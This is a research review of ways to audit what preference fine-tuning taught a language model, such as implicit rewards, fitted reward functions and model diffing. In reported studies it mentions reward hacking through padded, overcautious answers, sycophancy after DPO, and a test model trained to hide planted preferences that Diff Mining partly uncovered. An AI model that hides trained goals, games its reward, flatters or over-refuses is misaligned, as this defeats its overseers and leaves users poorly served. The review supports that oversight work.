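Christian and colleagues checked that their score could find a known change by training a version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to favour ten words: respect, authority, tradition, honor, obedience, permission, hierarchy, leadership, duty and compliance. They paired each word with 36 prompts and trained the model to imitate the resulting 360 examples for 50 passes. It then answered each of the nine held-out prompts with one of the ten words.

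They compared eight ways of scoring the difference between the original model and the altered one. When they formatted the test prompts as in training, four of the eight scores, including the mixture-weighted one, ranked the ten words as the top ten. With different formatting, the mixture-weighted score performed as well as one weighted by the altered model's probability alone. They preferred the mixture-weighted score because swapping the two models only reverses the score's sign. When they averaged the scores over ten lists of moral vocabulary, only the list containing the trained words scored above zero.

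This was an easy test because the answers were single words and the training was so heavy that anyone could have discovered the change by asking the model a few questions. The training used imitation, so the result shows that the score can find a change in the weights, but not that it can tell whether preferences caused the change.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian and colleagues then compared chat versions of Gemma 2 with those of Meta's Llama 3. Neither family was built from the other, but the formula still gives a reward that would turn one into the other. They limited the comparison to the 85,517 tokens in both vocabularies. For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the top token for turning Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B was "Freedom" (0.50). A Markdown formatting mark (−0.51) and "Love" (−0.39) were at the other end of the ranking.

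"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion. "Love" was always one of the two lowest tokens, and the gap generally grew with model size. However, the method scores single tokens, so it misses the full probability of any word that spans several. For the two small models, the third and fourth tokens in the list were "Un" and "Cur", presumably the beginnings of longer words.

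The difference existed before fine-tuning. Christian and colleagues used a dictionary, compiled by psychologists, of words about agency (individual goals, such as "success") and communion (relationships, such as "family"). When prompted for the best thing, both the pretrained and chat versions of Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher than Llama did.

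### Reward models keep some of their base model's leanings

Developers usually build a reward model by further training a language model on preference data. Christian and colleagues found the same division between Llama-based and Gemma-based models among ten leading reward models. The developers had used different data and methods, so the team also trained its own pairs of reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference data and settings.

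With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing, without closing. In a separate series that used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to weaken it substantially. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B leaned further towards communion than the Gemma one, and its gap with the Llama one persisted even at 106,000 pairs.

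A gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and may have preserved its leanings too. The amounts of data needed are therefore specific to these small models, this pair of values and the training method.

These results make it harder to attribute a preference to fine-tuning. If an assistant built on Gemma puts love above freedom, an auditor can't tell from the finished model alone whether that preference came from pretraining. The log-ratio between the finished model and the supervised checkpoint isolates the change made by preference fine-tuning, so if it is higher for "Love" than for "Freedom", that stage strengthened the preference.

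An auditor still couldn't yet conclude that the raters preferred love. If the developer also built its reward model on Gemma, the reward model could have favoured love before it was trained on any ratings, and reinforcement learning could have passed this preference on to the assistant. Christian and colleagues didn't use their reward models to train assistants, so their work doesn't show how large this effect would be. To separate the raters' influence from the base model's, the auditor would need the preference data, or a second reward model trained on the same data from a different base.

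### Ranking answers that training never covered

An audit of values almost always uses prompts and answers that the developer's raters never saw. The implicit reward for these answers is informative about the raters' preferences only if training generalised from the answers they did see. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises compared with a separate, or explicit, reward model.

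Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of implicit and explicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on each of three preference datasets, once with DPO and once as explicit reward models. They then measured how often each trained model picked the preferred answer in held-out pairs from the same dataset and in pairs from five other datasets.

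The implicit reward and the explicit model performed about equally well on held-out pairs from the same dataset, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in more than 90% of runs. The implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. For Gemma 2B trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human ratings, both methods scored 70.8% on held-out pairs, but on the other datasets the implicit reward scored 59.7% and the explicit model 64.1%.

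For an auditor, the drop in accuracy from 70.8% to 59.7% matters more than the difference between methods. Some of the drop may reflect disagreement between raters, since people labelled some of the datasets and GPT-4 labelled others. A model that had learned one group's preferences perfectly would still be less accurate at predicting another group's choices. Lin and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping the labellers the same and changing only the prompts or only the source of the answers. The implicit reward still did worse than the explicit model in those tests.

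By contrast, *RM-Bench*, published the same year, found that DPO models outperformed explicit reward models trained on the same data, as long as the reference model was available. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow a wide range of preferences. The DPO version of Tülu 3 8B, with its supervised checkpoint as the reference, chose correctly in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model. The two had different training data, so the gap isn't due to the method alone. Tülu also wasn't trained on the benchmark's preferences, so its low score doesn't mean that the log-ratios misrepresent its own training.

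### Why a change of wording can reverse the ranking

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, explain why the two kinds of reward generalise differently. A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An explicit reward model computes its score from this representation, whereas the implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the particular tokens in the answer.

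Suppose the raters prefer an answer that begins with "Yes". Training raises the probability of "Yes" as the first word. Because the probabilities of all possible first words must add up to 1, others have to fall, possibly including that of "Certainly". An answer that begins with "Certainly" can then lose implicit reward even though it means the same thing. Razin and colleagues derived how a single training step affects an answer outside the training data, assuming that the hidden representations stay fixed. The new answer's reward rises if it has the same token as the preferred answer in a similar context, but can fall if it has a different token that would have fitted equally well.

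The researchers tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit reward models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Training the models to prefer agreement in the original wording had made their implicit rewards favour disagreement in the paraphrases.

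An auditor who tested that model on newly written answers, and took the log-ratios as a record of what the raters wanted, would have reported the opposite of the preference in the data. The log-ratios would have been correct, because training had raised the probability of the new disagreeing answers relative to the new agreeing ones.

Real preference data contains far more than eight answers, and the effect there is milder. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a general chat dataset, UltraFeedback, and on a maths dataset, RewardMATH. The average accuracies were:

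| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same test with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

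In the fifth row, the implicit reward fell from near-perfect to chance when the maths answers came from a different source, so it had mostly learned how the answers in one dataset were written. The third row shows the opposite pattern, with chat-trained implicit rewards doing better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reasons to future work. The first row also differs from Lin and colleagues' finding of near-equality on held-out pairs, which suggests that the size of the gap depends on details of the models and training.

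An auditor can guard against this by writing each answer in several ways and reporting how often the ranking stays the same. Samples from the reference model are useful because developers often build preference pairs from model-written answers, so the samples' wording is more likely to resemble the training data. If the ranking changes with the wording, the result shows how training treated certain phrases, and the auditor shouldn't describe it as a value.

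Despite these weaknesses, the implicit reward can reveal preferences that an auditor would miss by only sampling the model's answers. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer valid routes through a network, meaning those that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route than for an invalid one 99.3% of the time, yet the model never produced a valid route. Training had multiplied the probability of valid routes, but it started so low that they remained very unlikely.

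### How much of a reward reaches the finished model

When a developer uses a reward model and reinforcement learning, the log-ratio can also understate what the reward model favoured. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) measured this in *Behavioral Canaries* while developing a way to detect whether a company trains on its users' documents. In 1% of the training examples, they put a rare marker in the document and arranged the feedback to favour answers containing a distinctive pattern, such as a string of emoji or capital letters.

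For a document question-answering dataset, the marker raised the reward model's score for an answer with the pattern by 0.48. After reinforcement learning, the marker raised the language model's log-probability of producing the pattern by only about 0.08, or 17% of the increase in the reward model's score. For a dataset of meeting summaries, the increases were 0.53 for the reward model and 0.12 for the language model, or 23%.

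These percentages don't transfer to other models, because each is a change in log-probability divided by a change in reward. Doubling both the reward model's scores and the penalty would leave the ideal trained model unchanged but halve the percentage. The experiments also used small models, with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues set the penalty, β, to 0.01 for one training algorithm and 0.04 for the other. Under the ideal formula, a reward gap of 0.48 between two answers to the same prompt would produce a log-ratio gap of 48 or 12, respectively. The formula doesn't apply exactly here, because their measurements compare prompts with and without the marker, but the observed shift of 0.08 is more than a hundred times smaller than either value. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a model generates, and a short run gives it few chances to generate an odd string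 of characters. An auditor who multiplied the observed shift by β would conclude that the pattern had almost no effect on the reward model's scores.

The size of a log-ratio therefore doesn't reliably show how strongly the raters felt. In the WebGPT example, the reward model greatly exaggerated the raters' slight preference for length, whereas here the language model learned only a small part of what its reward model favoured. An auditor who sees only the finished model and its reference can't tell how large either effect was.

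A small shift can also be hard to detect. Chen and colleagues trained 100 models on each dataset, half of them with access to the documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the models trained without the documents, their test caught 67% of the models trained with the documents on the question-answering data and 60% on the meeting summaries. Some models trained by the same procedure showed a strong shift, while others were indistinguishable from models that had never seen the marker. When only 0.1% of the training examples carried the marker, the average shift was close to zero.

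## Fitting a separate reward function to the model's outputs

An auditor with both sets of weights can compute the log-ratio of any answer exactly, yet several research teams have trained a new function to approximate it. The log-ratio depends on an answer's exact wording, so a paraphrase can reverse a ranking, and it reduces everything training changed about an answer to one number. A function that scores an answer from its hidden representation can be less sensitive to wording and can generalize to text that neither model wrote. If the function is designed for it, an auditor can also split its score into readable parts, such as politeness and length.

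Fitting a separate reward function requires only samples from the fine-tuned model and an earlier version, so an auditor can use this method even when the developer offers the earlier version only through an online service, or when the two models split text into tokens differently.

### Guessing which model wrote an answer

Samples are enough because the log-ratio determines how well anyone can guess which model wrote an answer. In the business-plan example, the reference model gave the blunt answer with probability 0.5 and the flattering one with probability 0.2. Fine-tuning changed these to 0.179 and 0.529. Suppose an auditor draws one answer from each model. The probability that the fine-tuned model gives the flattering answer and the reference model gives the blunt one is 0.529 × 0.5, or 0.265. The probability of the reverse is 0.179 × 0.2, or 0.036. If the auditor gets one answer of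 each kind, the odds are therefore 7.4 to 1 that the flattering one came from the fine-tuned model. The logarithm of 7.4 is 2, which is the difference between the two answers' log-ratios and, with β at 1, between their rewards.

To estimate those odds, an auditor trains a function to make the guess and uses its score as an estimate of the log-ratio. This is inverse reinforcement learning with the fine-tuned model as the agent and its answers as the behaviour to explain. Drawing many pairs and counting would be impractical because real answers almost never repeat.

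The fitted reward function can't determine anything that the exact log-ratio doesn't determine under the identifiability theorems, such as the constant for each prompt. It also misses changes in the probability of answers that neither model produces. In the route-finding experiment by Razin and colleagues, for example, the samples used to fit the function would have contained no valid routes.

An early attempt to recover feedback from a trained model used its internal activations instead of its outputs. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) trained probes, small statistical models that make predictions from activations. For models trained with DPO on helpfulness or toxicity data, the probes distinguished text deserving good feedback from text deserving bad feedback at least 99.8% of the time. Probes on the same models before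 DPO might have done nearly as well, since polite and toxic text differ in many ways that any language model represents.

A graded reward was much harder to recover. Marks and colleagues trained three small models to continue film reviews positively, using a reward that summed each word's rating in a sentiment dictionary. They compared the probes' predictions for single words with the dictionary ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.02 and 0.09. The probes usually got a word's sign right, but one predicted −0.81 for "precious", which the dictionary rates 2.7.

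### Fitting with a margin

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, worked from outputs. They used maximum-margin fitting, which looks for a score that separates the fine-tuned model's texts from the earlier model's by as wide a gap as possible. They took a language model's hidden representation h of each text, kept that model frozen, and trained only a weight for each number in h:

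score = w · h + b

For each pair of texts, let x be the score of the non-toxic text minus the score of the toxic one. The loss is −x if the order is right and −2x if it is wrong, so mistakes count twice as much. Since the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, the size of the scores depends on the training settings and does not indicate the size of the original rewards.

A toy version used sentences such as "The neighbour is pleasant". A Pythia model with 70 million parameters initially chose a toxic adjective in 151 of 500 completions. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of about +0.5 for adjectives on a non-toxic list and −0.5 for those on a toxic list. After this training, the model chose no toxic adjectives. They fitted a reward function to toxic completions from before the training and non-toxic ones from after it, then used the function to classify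 sentences.

The fitted reward had a precision of 0.75, so a quarter of the sentences it flagged should not have been flagged, and a recall of 0.90, so it found 90% of those it should have flagged. On a balanced set of sentences, it would classify about 80% correctly. The true reward only checked two lists of words, so a perfect reconstruction would have classified every sentence correctly. Kendall's tau between the fitted and true rewards was 0.40, which is harder to interpret because the true reward varied only by random noise within each list, so there was no real order to recover there.

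The main experiment used Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters and online comments from the Jigsaw dataset, which people had labelled for toxicity. The fitted rewards classified 84.15% and 88.52% of test comments correctly, slightly better than the true reward model, the toxicity classifier that had supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

The training pairs made this task much easier than an audit. Joselowitz and colleagues drew them from 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic comments, which stood in for a model's outputs before and after perfect training. Because the text was already sorted by toxicity, fitting a reward amounted to training a toxicity classifier. In an audit, the model produces a mixture of toxic and non-toxic text both before and after fine-tuning, and the auditor may not know to sort it by toxicity.

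The researchers also fitted rewards to outputs from before and after a training run that barely changed the model's toxicity. The reward fitted to the smaller model's outputs classified every test comment as non-toxic, and the one fitted to the larger model's outputs detected only 18.4% of the toxic comments. This could be the right result for a model that hardly changed, but it also means the method's success depended on well-separated examples.

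A fitted reward model can also classify toxicity better than the true reward model without recovering its reward. The true reward model makes mistakes, and a faithful reconstruction would repeat them. An auditor especially wants to find those mistakes, because they are where training rewarded something the developer didn't intend.

An appendix to the paper compares the fitted and true rewards. The larger model's successful fit agreed with the true reward model on 72.0% of test comments, only about 8 percentage points more than the failed fit that called everything non-toxic, which agreed on 64.2%. In more than half of the disagreements, the successful fit was the one that matched the human label. These cases raised its accuracy on toxicity but made it a worse reconstruction of the true reward. The error rates in the appendix imply accuracies of about 75% and 85%, lower than the headline figures.

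In one comment, a Wikipedia editor told another to stop changing a page and ended with an insult. Removing the insult raised the true reward from 1.28 to 4.13. The reward fitted to the smaller model rose only from 1.37 to 1.39, while the reward fitted to the larger model rose from −8.74 to −2.27. Because the larger model's fitted reward was still negative, an auditor relying on it would conclude that training had penalised the comment even without the insult.

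Joselowitz and colleagues saved the fitted reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of the saved versions classified comments about equally well but gave them different scores, with some mainly penalising toxicity and others mainly rewarding its absence. The researchers consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits its needs. But an auditor needs to identify the reward the developer actually used, and can't do so from these fits.

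*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, describes failure-aware fitting, which is meant to narrow the choice of rewards. The method adds a second part to the reward and trains it only on pairs that the fit got wrong or nearly tied, with a stricter requirement for separating them. Models retrained with the resulting reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for ordinary fitting and 4% for the true reward. The version that needed no toxicity labels classified text better than ordinary fitting (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.802 against 0.760) but was further from the true reward (a distance of 0.822 against 0.709, ignoring differences of scale and starting point). A version that used toxicity labels to find the failures was closer, at 0.628. Patel and colleagues prove that the extra requirements reduce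 the number of rewards that fit, but not that the true reward is among those that remain.

### Estimating a range of rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimated how plausible each possible reward is instead of choosing a single one. They used reinforcement learning with a toxicity classifier to train six models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.2 1B. For each prompt, they then paired continuations from the model before and after this training, and treated the fine-tuned model's continuation as the preferred one.

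The method turns each continuation into a fixed list of features φ, taken from the language model's internal representation, and scores it as θ · φ, with one weight in θ for each feature. The calculation has three parts:

- **The prior** describes the weights before any evidence. Each follows a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread for every feature.
- **The likelihood** is the probability of the observed preferences for a given set of weights. For each pair it is σ(α · θ · (φ(fine-tuned) − φ(reference))), where α is a fixed scale. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, and also the formula for guessing which model wrote which answer.
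- **The posterior** multiplies the prior by the likelihood of every pair and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the only feature is whether a text contains a swear word, and its weight is −2, 0 or 2, all equally likely at first. In one pair, the reference model's text contains a swear word and the fine-tuned model's doesn't. With α at 1, the three weights give this result probabilities of 88%, 50% and 12%, so the posterior probability of −2 rises from 33% to 59%. After five such pairs, it is 94%.

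Real representations have hundreds or thousands of features, and the exact posterior is too hard to compute. Bou and colleagues approximated it with a separate bell curve for each weight. They divided the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. For Llama 3.2 1B, the posterior narrowed in every round, accuracy improved, and predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely. They interpret the narrowing as evidence that fewer rewards remain consistent with the model's behaviour.

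The narrowing is weak evidence of that, because their formula guarantees it. Each pair whose texts differ in some feature reduces the estimated uncertainty about that feature's weight, whichever text came from the fine-tuned model. The posterior would also narrow if an auditor swapped the two texts in random pairs. It would usually narrow faster, because a pair reduces uncertainty most when the formula gives each text about an even chance of being preferred. Improved accuracy on held-out pairs is better evidence, since randomly swapped pairs would not produce it.

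The approximation can also hide ambiguity. Suppose the fine-tuned model uses fewer swear words and fewer capital letters, and the two always occur together in the samples. The data can determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between them. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, the exact posterior leaves each with a standard deviation of about 0.7 even after unlimited data. The approximation treats the weights as independent, so its reported standard deviations shrink towards zero. An auditor would see a seemingly precise estimate of how much training rewarded avoiding capital letters, even though the samples can't separate that from the reward for avoiding swear words.

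A third problem is that the true reward may not be among the candidates. The score depends only on the continuation, so a refusal gets the same score whether the user asked for a bomb recipe or a cake recipe. If training rewarded refusing the first and answering the second, no choice of weights could represent that, but the posterior would still narrow around some set of weights. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear score on frozen features is restrictive, and that weak features can hide the structure of a task. Their posterior assumes the linear model is right and measures only uncertainty about its weights, so a narrow posterior doesn't show that the model is right.

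They also tested whether the method would flag text that it couldn't judge reliably. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, uncertainty was higher for the resulting continuations. More generally, the uncertainty of a text's score correlated at 0.989 with the text's distance from the training data. In a linear model, much of this correlation follows from the formula, because both uncertainty and distance grow with the size of the text's features. The check is useful for finding unfamiliar text, but it wouldn't expose a misleading pattern that ran through all the training pairs, because text with that pattern would resemble the training data.

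Retraining the original Llama model provided stronger evidence. Bou and colleagues used the average weights from each round as the reward. With the weights from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With those from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. Retraining therefore showed that the first-round reward was bad, even though it already gave less toxic text higher scores. But many different rewards can reduce toxicity without ruining the text, so passing this test doesn't show that a fitted reward matches the original. At the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Bou and colleagues presented a version that extends the method to helpfulness, which is harder to judge by whether certain words appear.

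### Picking one answer out of five

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, replaced the linear score with a neural network that takes both the prompt and the answer. For each prompt, they drew one answer from the fine-tuned model and four from the reference model, and trained the network to identify the fine-tuned model's answer. If R is the network's score, the probability it assigns to candidate i is

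exp(R(i)) / Σ exp(R(j))

where the sum covers all five candidates. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct candidate.

The loss doesn't involve Z, the total that makes the earlier formula for the implicit reward impossible to compute in full. To see why, suppose the fine-tuned model wrote candidate i and the reference model wrote the others. The probability of drawing these five answers is p(i) multiplied by q for each of the other four. Substituting p = q · exp(r/β) / Z gives

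(q(1) · q(2) · q(3) · q(4) · q(5)) · exp(r(i)/β) / Z

The product in brackets and Z are the same whichever candidate came from the fine-tuned model. They cancel when the auditor divides by the sum of the five possibilities, leaving

exp(r(i)/β) / Σ exp(r(j)/β)

The network's probabilities match these when R equals r/β plus any constant that depends only on the prompt. The fitted score is therefore the reward divided by β, like the log-ratio. Beigi and colleagues include β in their first formula but omit it from the next, and the omission makes the fitted score look like the reward. If β is 0.1, a reward gap of 1 appears as a score gap of 10.

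They tested the method on versions of Llama 2 7B trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the fitted and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the paper's summary reports the highest figure. The two rewards agreed on which of two answers was better in 84% to 88% of cases. With 5,000 training examples instead of 50,000, the rank correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79, so an auditor would need to collect many samples.

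Beigi and colleagues then trained the reference model again, using the fitted reward. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers to the original fine-tuned model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons. The researchers conclude that the two models are nearly indistinguishable, but a win rate near 50% shows only that GPT-4 chose each model's answers about equally often. Two models that favour different political parties could also tie in such a test.

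In one of their comparisons, the reference model earned 2.15 from the true reward model, the original fine-tuned model 4.55 and the retrained one 4.41, so retraining recovered 94% of the gain in reward. It closed only about half of the distance to the original fine-tuned model as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which fell from 0.0458 to 0.024. DPO on the same outputs, with the fine-tuned model's answers as the preferred ones, did slightly better on both measures, with a reward of 4.52 and a divergence of 0.018.

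### Turning the score into a scorecard

A DPO model's log-ratio doesn't come with an explanation, which is the main reason to prefer the separate network despite its slightly worse results. The network's last step multiplies a list of internal numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. Beigi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates such a list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because the last step is a simple sum, each feature contributes a definite amount to the score:

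score ≈ weight(1) · activity(1) + weight(2) · activity(2) + … + constant

They used this scorecard to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without giving a better answer. The method needs examples of reward hacking, such as long answers that scored well despite being poor. For each feature, it compares the average contribution in these examples with the average across ordinary text. Suppose a feature for restating the question normally contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but contributes 0.5 in the examples. The researchers would flag it because it is three standard deviations above normal and their threshold is two.

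For a model that wrote overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o described the text that activated them most strongly, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For an overcautious model, they found 19 features related to refusals, hedging and safety phrases. In the length test, the combined contribution of the flagged features ranked a hacked example above an ordinary one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple rule based on length.

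Beigi and colleagues write that the method found these patterns without anyone specifying them in advance, but it relied on about 100 to 500 known examples of hacking, and the descriptions came from text in those examples. An auditor who suspects that a model pads its answers could use the method to learn how it does so. Without a suspicion, the auditor could still read the features with the largest weights, but would have no way to tell which were harmful. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) instead uses checkpoints from during training to express the reward as a set of objectives in plain language.

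A scorecard also describes only differences between the two models' answers, which can include side effects of training, such as Olmo 3's increased sycophancy after DPO. If the network used this difference to tell the models apart, the scorecard would probably list agreement with the user as something training rewarded, and the auditor would attribute a real change in the model to a preference that nobody expressed.

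### What to demand of a fitted reward

An auditor who has the weights can compare the fitted score with the exact log-ratio, one prompt at a time, on answers that were not used in the fit. Where the two disagree, the auditor should paraphrase the answer several times. If the fitted score stays steady across the paraphrases while the log-ratio varies widely, the fit may be ignoring differences in wording, as intended. If the log-ratio is steady too, the fit is probably wrong.

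The fit should use every sampled answer, or a random selection, because sorting the answers by a property such as toxicity builds the expected result into the data. As a control, the auditor can run the whole procedure on two batches of answers from the same model. The fitted function should be unable to distinguish new answers from the two batches, and any apparent "reward" is an artefact of the method. The auditor should also fit several functions with different features and network designs, and report only the preferences on which the accurate functions agree.

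Researchers who claim to have recovered the true reward should test their method on a model whose reward is known and contains a deliberate mistake. For example, they could train a model with a toxicity classifier that also penalises harmless mentions of a particular city. A fitted reward that had learned only the usual meaning of toxicity would score well against human labels but miss the penalty. They should also compare the fitted reward's agreement with the true reward to that of simple alternatives, such as answer length or a constant verdict, which came within 8 points of the best fit in the Jigsaw experiment.

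If the evidence includes a retrained model, the auditor should compare it with the original on subjects the fitting data didn't cover, looking at both the kinds of answers they give and the quality of those answers. For a scorecard, someone who hasn't seen the examples used to label a feature should predict from the label which new answers will activate the feature. The auditor can then add or remove the named trait in otherwise identical answers and check that both the feature's contribution and the exact log-ratio change as the label implies.

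## Searching for unknown changes by comparing two models

Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find what changed between them. The auditor doesn't need to suspect a particular change beforehand, whereas matched answers can only test an existing suspicion. The methods differ mainly in whether they compare the models' answers, internal activations, scores for possible next tokens, or weights.

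### Answers and activations

The simplest approach is to give both models the same prompts and ask a third language model how their answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared this with a method based on sparse autoencoders and found the two about equally accurate. The language model tended to describe a pattern of behaviour, while the autoencoder method's hypotheses often named a specific token or piece of syntax. But comparing answers missed a hidden assumption about gender in one test model, because it barely showed in what the model wrote. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that question both models. These agents found differences between a model with a secret behaviour and its base model but missed the secret behaviour itself, which the researchers attribute to the way the test model was made.

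Activations can reveal changes that don't appear in sampled answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the original and fine-tuned models over 10,000 ordinary web texts and recorded the activations halfway through the network at each of the first five tokens. For each position, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the texts. The average shows what fine-tuning added regardless of a text's subject.

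To interpret the result, they insert the average difference into a short prompt and record which words the model then predicts. They also use steering, which adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it writes and so exaggerates the change. One of their test models had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Inserting its average difference produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

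Minder and colleagues gave these readings to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. The agent, which could also send five prompts to both models, identified the broad subject for 91% of the test models. An agent without the readings identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

However, the test models all had narrow training. Twenty of them, for instance, had learned a set of false facts from thousands of documents on a single subject. When every document is about baking cakes, a model can predict them better if it is biased towards cakes at every token, and the method detects this constant bias. Adding one unrelated web text for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the training. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace.

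Preference data for a general assistant covers thousands of subjects, so it resembles chat tuning data far more than a set of documents about cake. An auditor who finds nothing with this method has therefore learned very little. The averaging can also cancel a preference that depends on context. If training made a model warmer towards one group of users and colder towards another, the average difference could be close to zero.

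### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for changes in the network's outputs instead. A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. For each token in a given context, they compute

Δ = logit under the fine-tuned model − logit under the original model

Within one context, Δ equals the token's log-ratio plus a number that is the same for every token, so both put the tokens in the same order. A ranking by log-ratio has the weakness that Christian and colleagues ran into, which is that tokens neither model would ever produce fill the top places. Diff Mining gets around this by counting over many contexts:

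1. Take 1,000 texts from a general web corpus and use the first 30 positions of each. This gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, list the K tokens whose logits rose most, with K = 100.
3. Count how many of the 30,000 lists contain each token, and keep the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token whose logit changed at random would appear in about 30 of the 30,000 lists, or 0.1%. A token that training raised nearly everywhere can appear in thousands, even if it is never a plausible next word, because a very unlikely token can still have a high log-ratio.

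The settings above are the researchers' suggested defaults. In tests on a small model, the results stayed good with a few hundred texts, about ten positions in each and any K of at least 100, and got worse below those values. The method needs only the next-token scores of two models with the same tokenizer, so it is practical for very large models.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of Qwen3 1.7B that had learned false facts about baking cakes. The training mixtures ranged from cake documents alone to twice as much unrelated web text as cake documents. Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant tokens for every mixture, and an agent that saw its tokens described the training more accurately. This is good evidence that Diff Mining still works when the training data is diluted with unrelated text, although the hidden part of the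 training covered only one subject.

**Separating several changes.** A single ranked list jumbles together everything that training changed. To sort it, Kocher and colleagues build a large table with a row for each context and a column for each token, keep the biggest rises in each row and set every other entry to zero. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents, to approximate the table as a product of two smaller ones:

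M ≈ W · H

Each row of H is a topic, a set of weighted tokens, and W records how strongly each topic is present in each context. Tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts end up in the same topic. The auditor must choose the number of topics.

They tried this on a model that had learned false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code. One topic contained words for baking and cookery in English and Chinese, and another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", along with a stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION", which came from the headings of the training documents. An auditor who hadn't seen the documents would have to recognise that this topic came from their formatting.

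A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had given false beliefs about 52 things reward models supposedly like or dislike, and had then trained to hide them. One pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52. "Chocolate" appeared in 12.5% of the token lists, matching a planted preference for adding chocolate to recipes even when it is unsuitable. Eight tokens, including "aluminum", "iron" and "atomic", matched a preference for giving the atomic number of any chemical element mentioned.

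Other reference texts revealed other preferences. With multilingual text, the top token was "color", and the list also included "verde" and "violet", which matched a planted preference for colour words in Spanish answers. With GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, "odds" came fourth, matching a preference for writing probabilities as odds. Web text had revealed neither preference. An auditor should therefore repeat the search with text from each setting that matters to the audit, such as medical questions or political arguments.

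The figure of one third probably overstates how well the method would work in a real audit. Kocher and colleagues knew the 52 preferences and could match tokens to them. An auditor wouldn't know the preferences, and would see "population" and "Tech" in a list that also contains "XYZ", "for" and several digits. The training was also unusual. "AI" was in 61% of the lists because every planted preference concerned AI reward models. Ordinary preference data rewards certain answers without discussing reward models, so training on it may produce lists with fewer revealing words.

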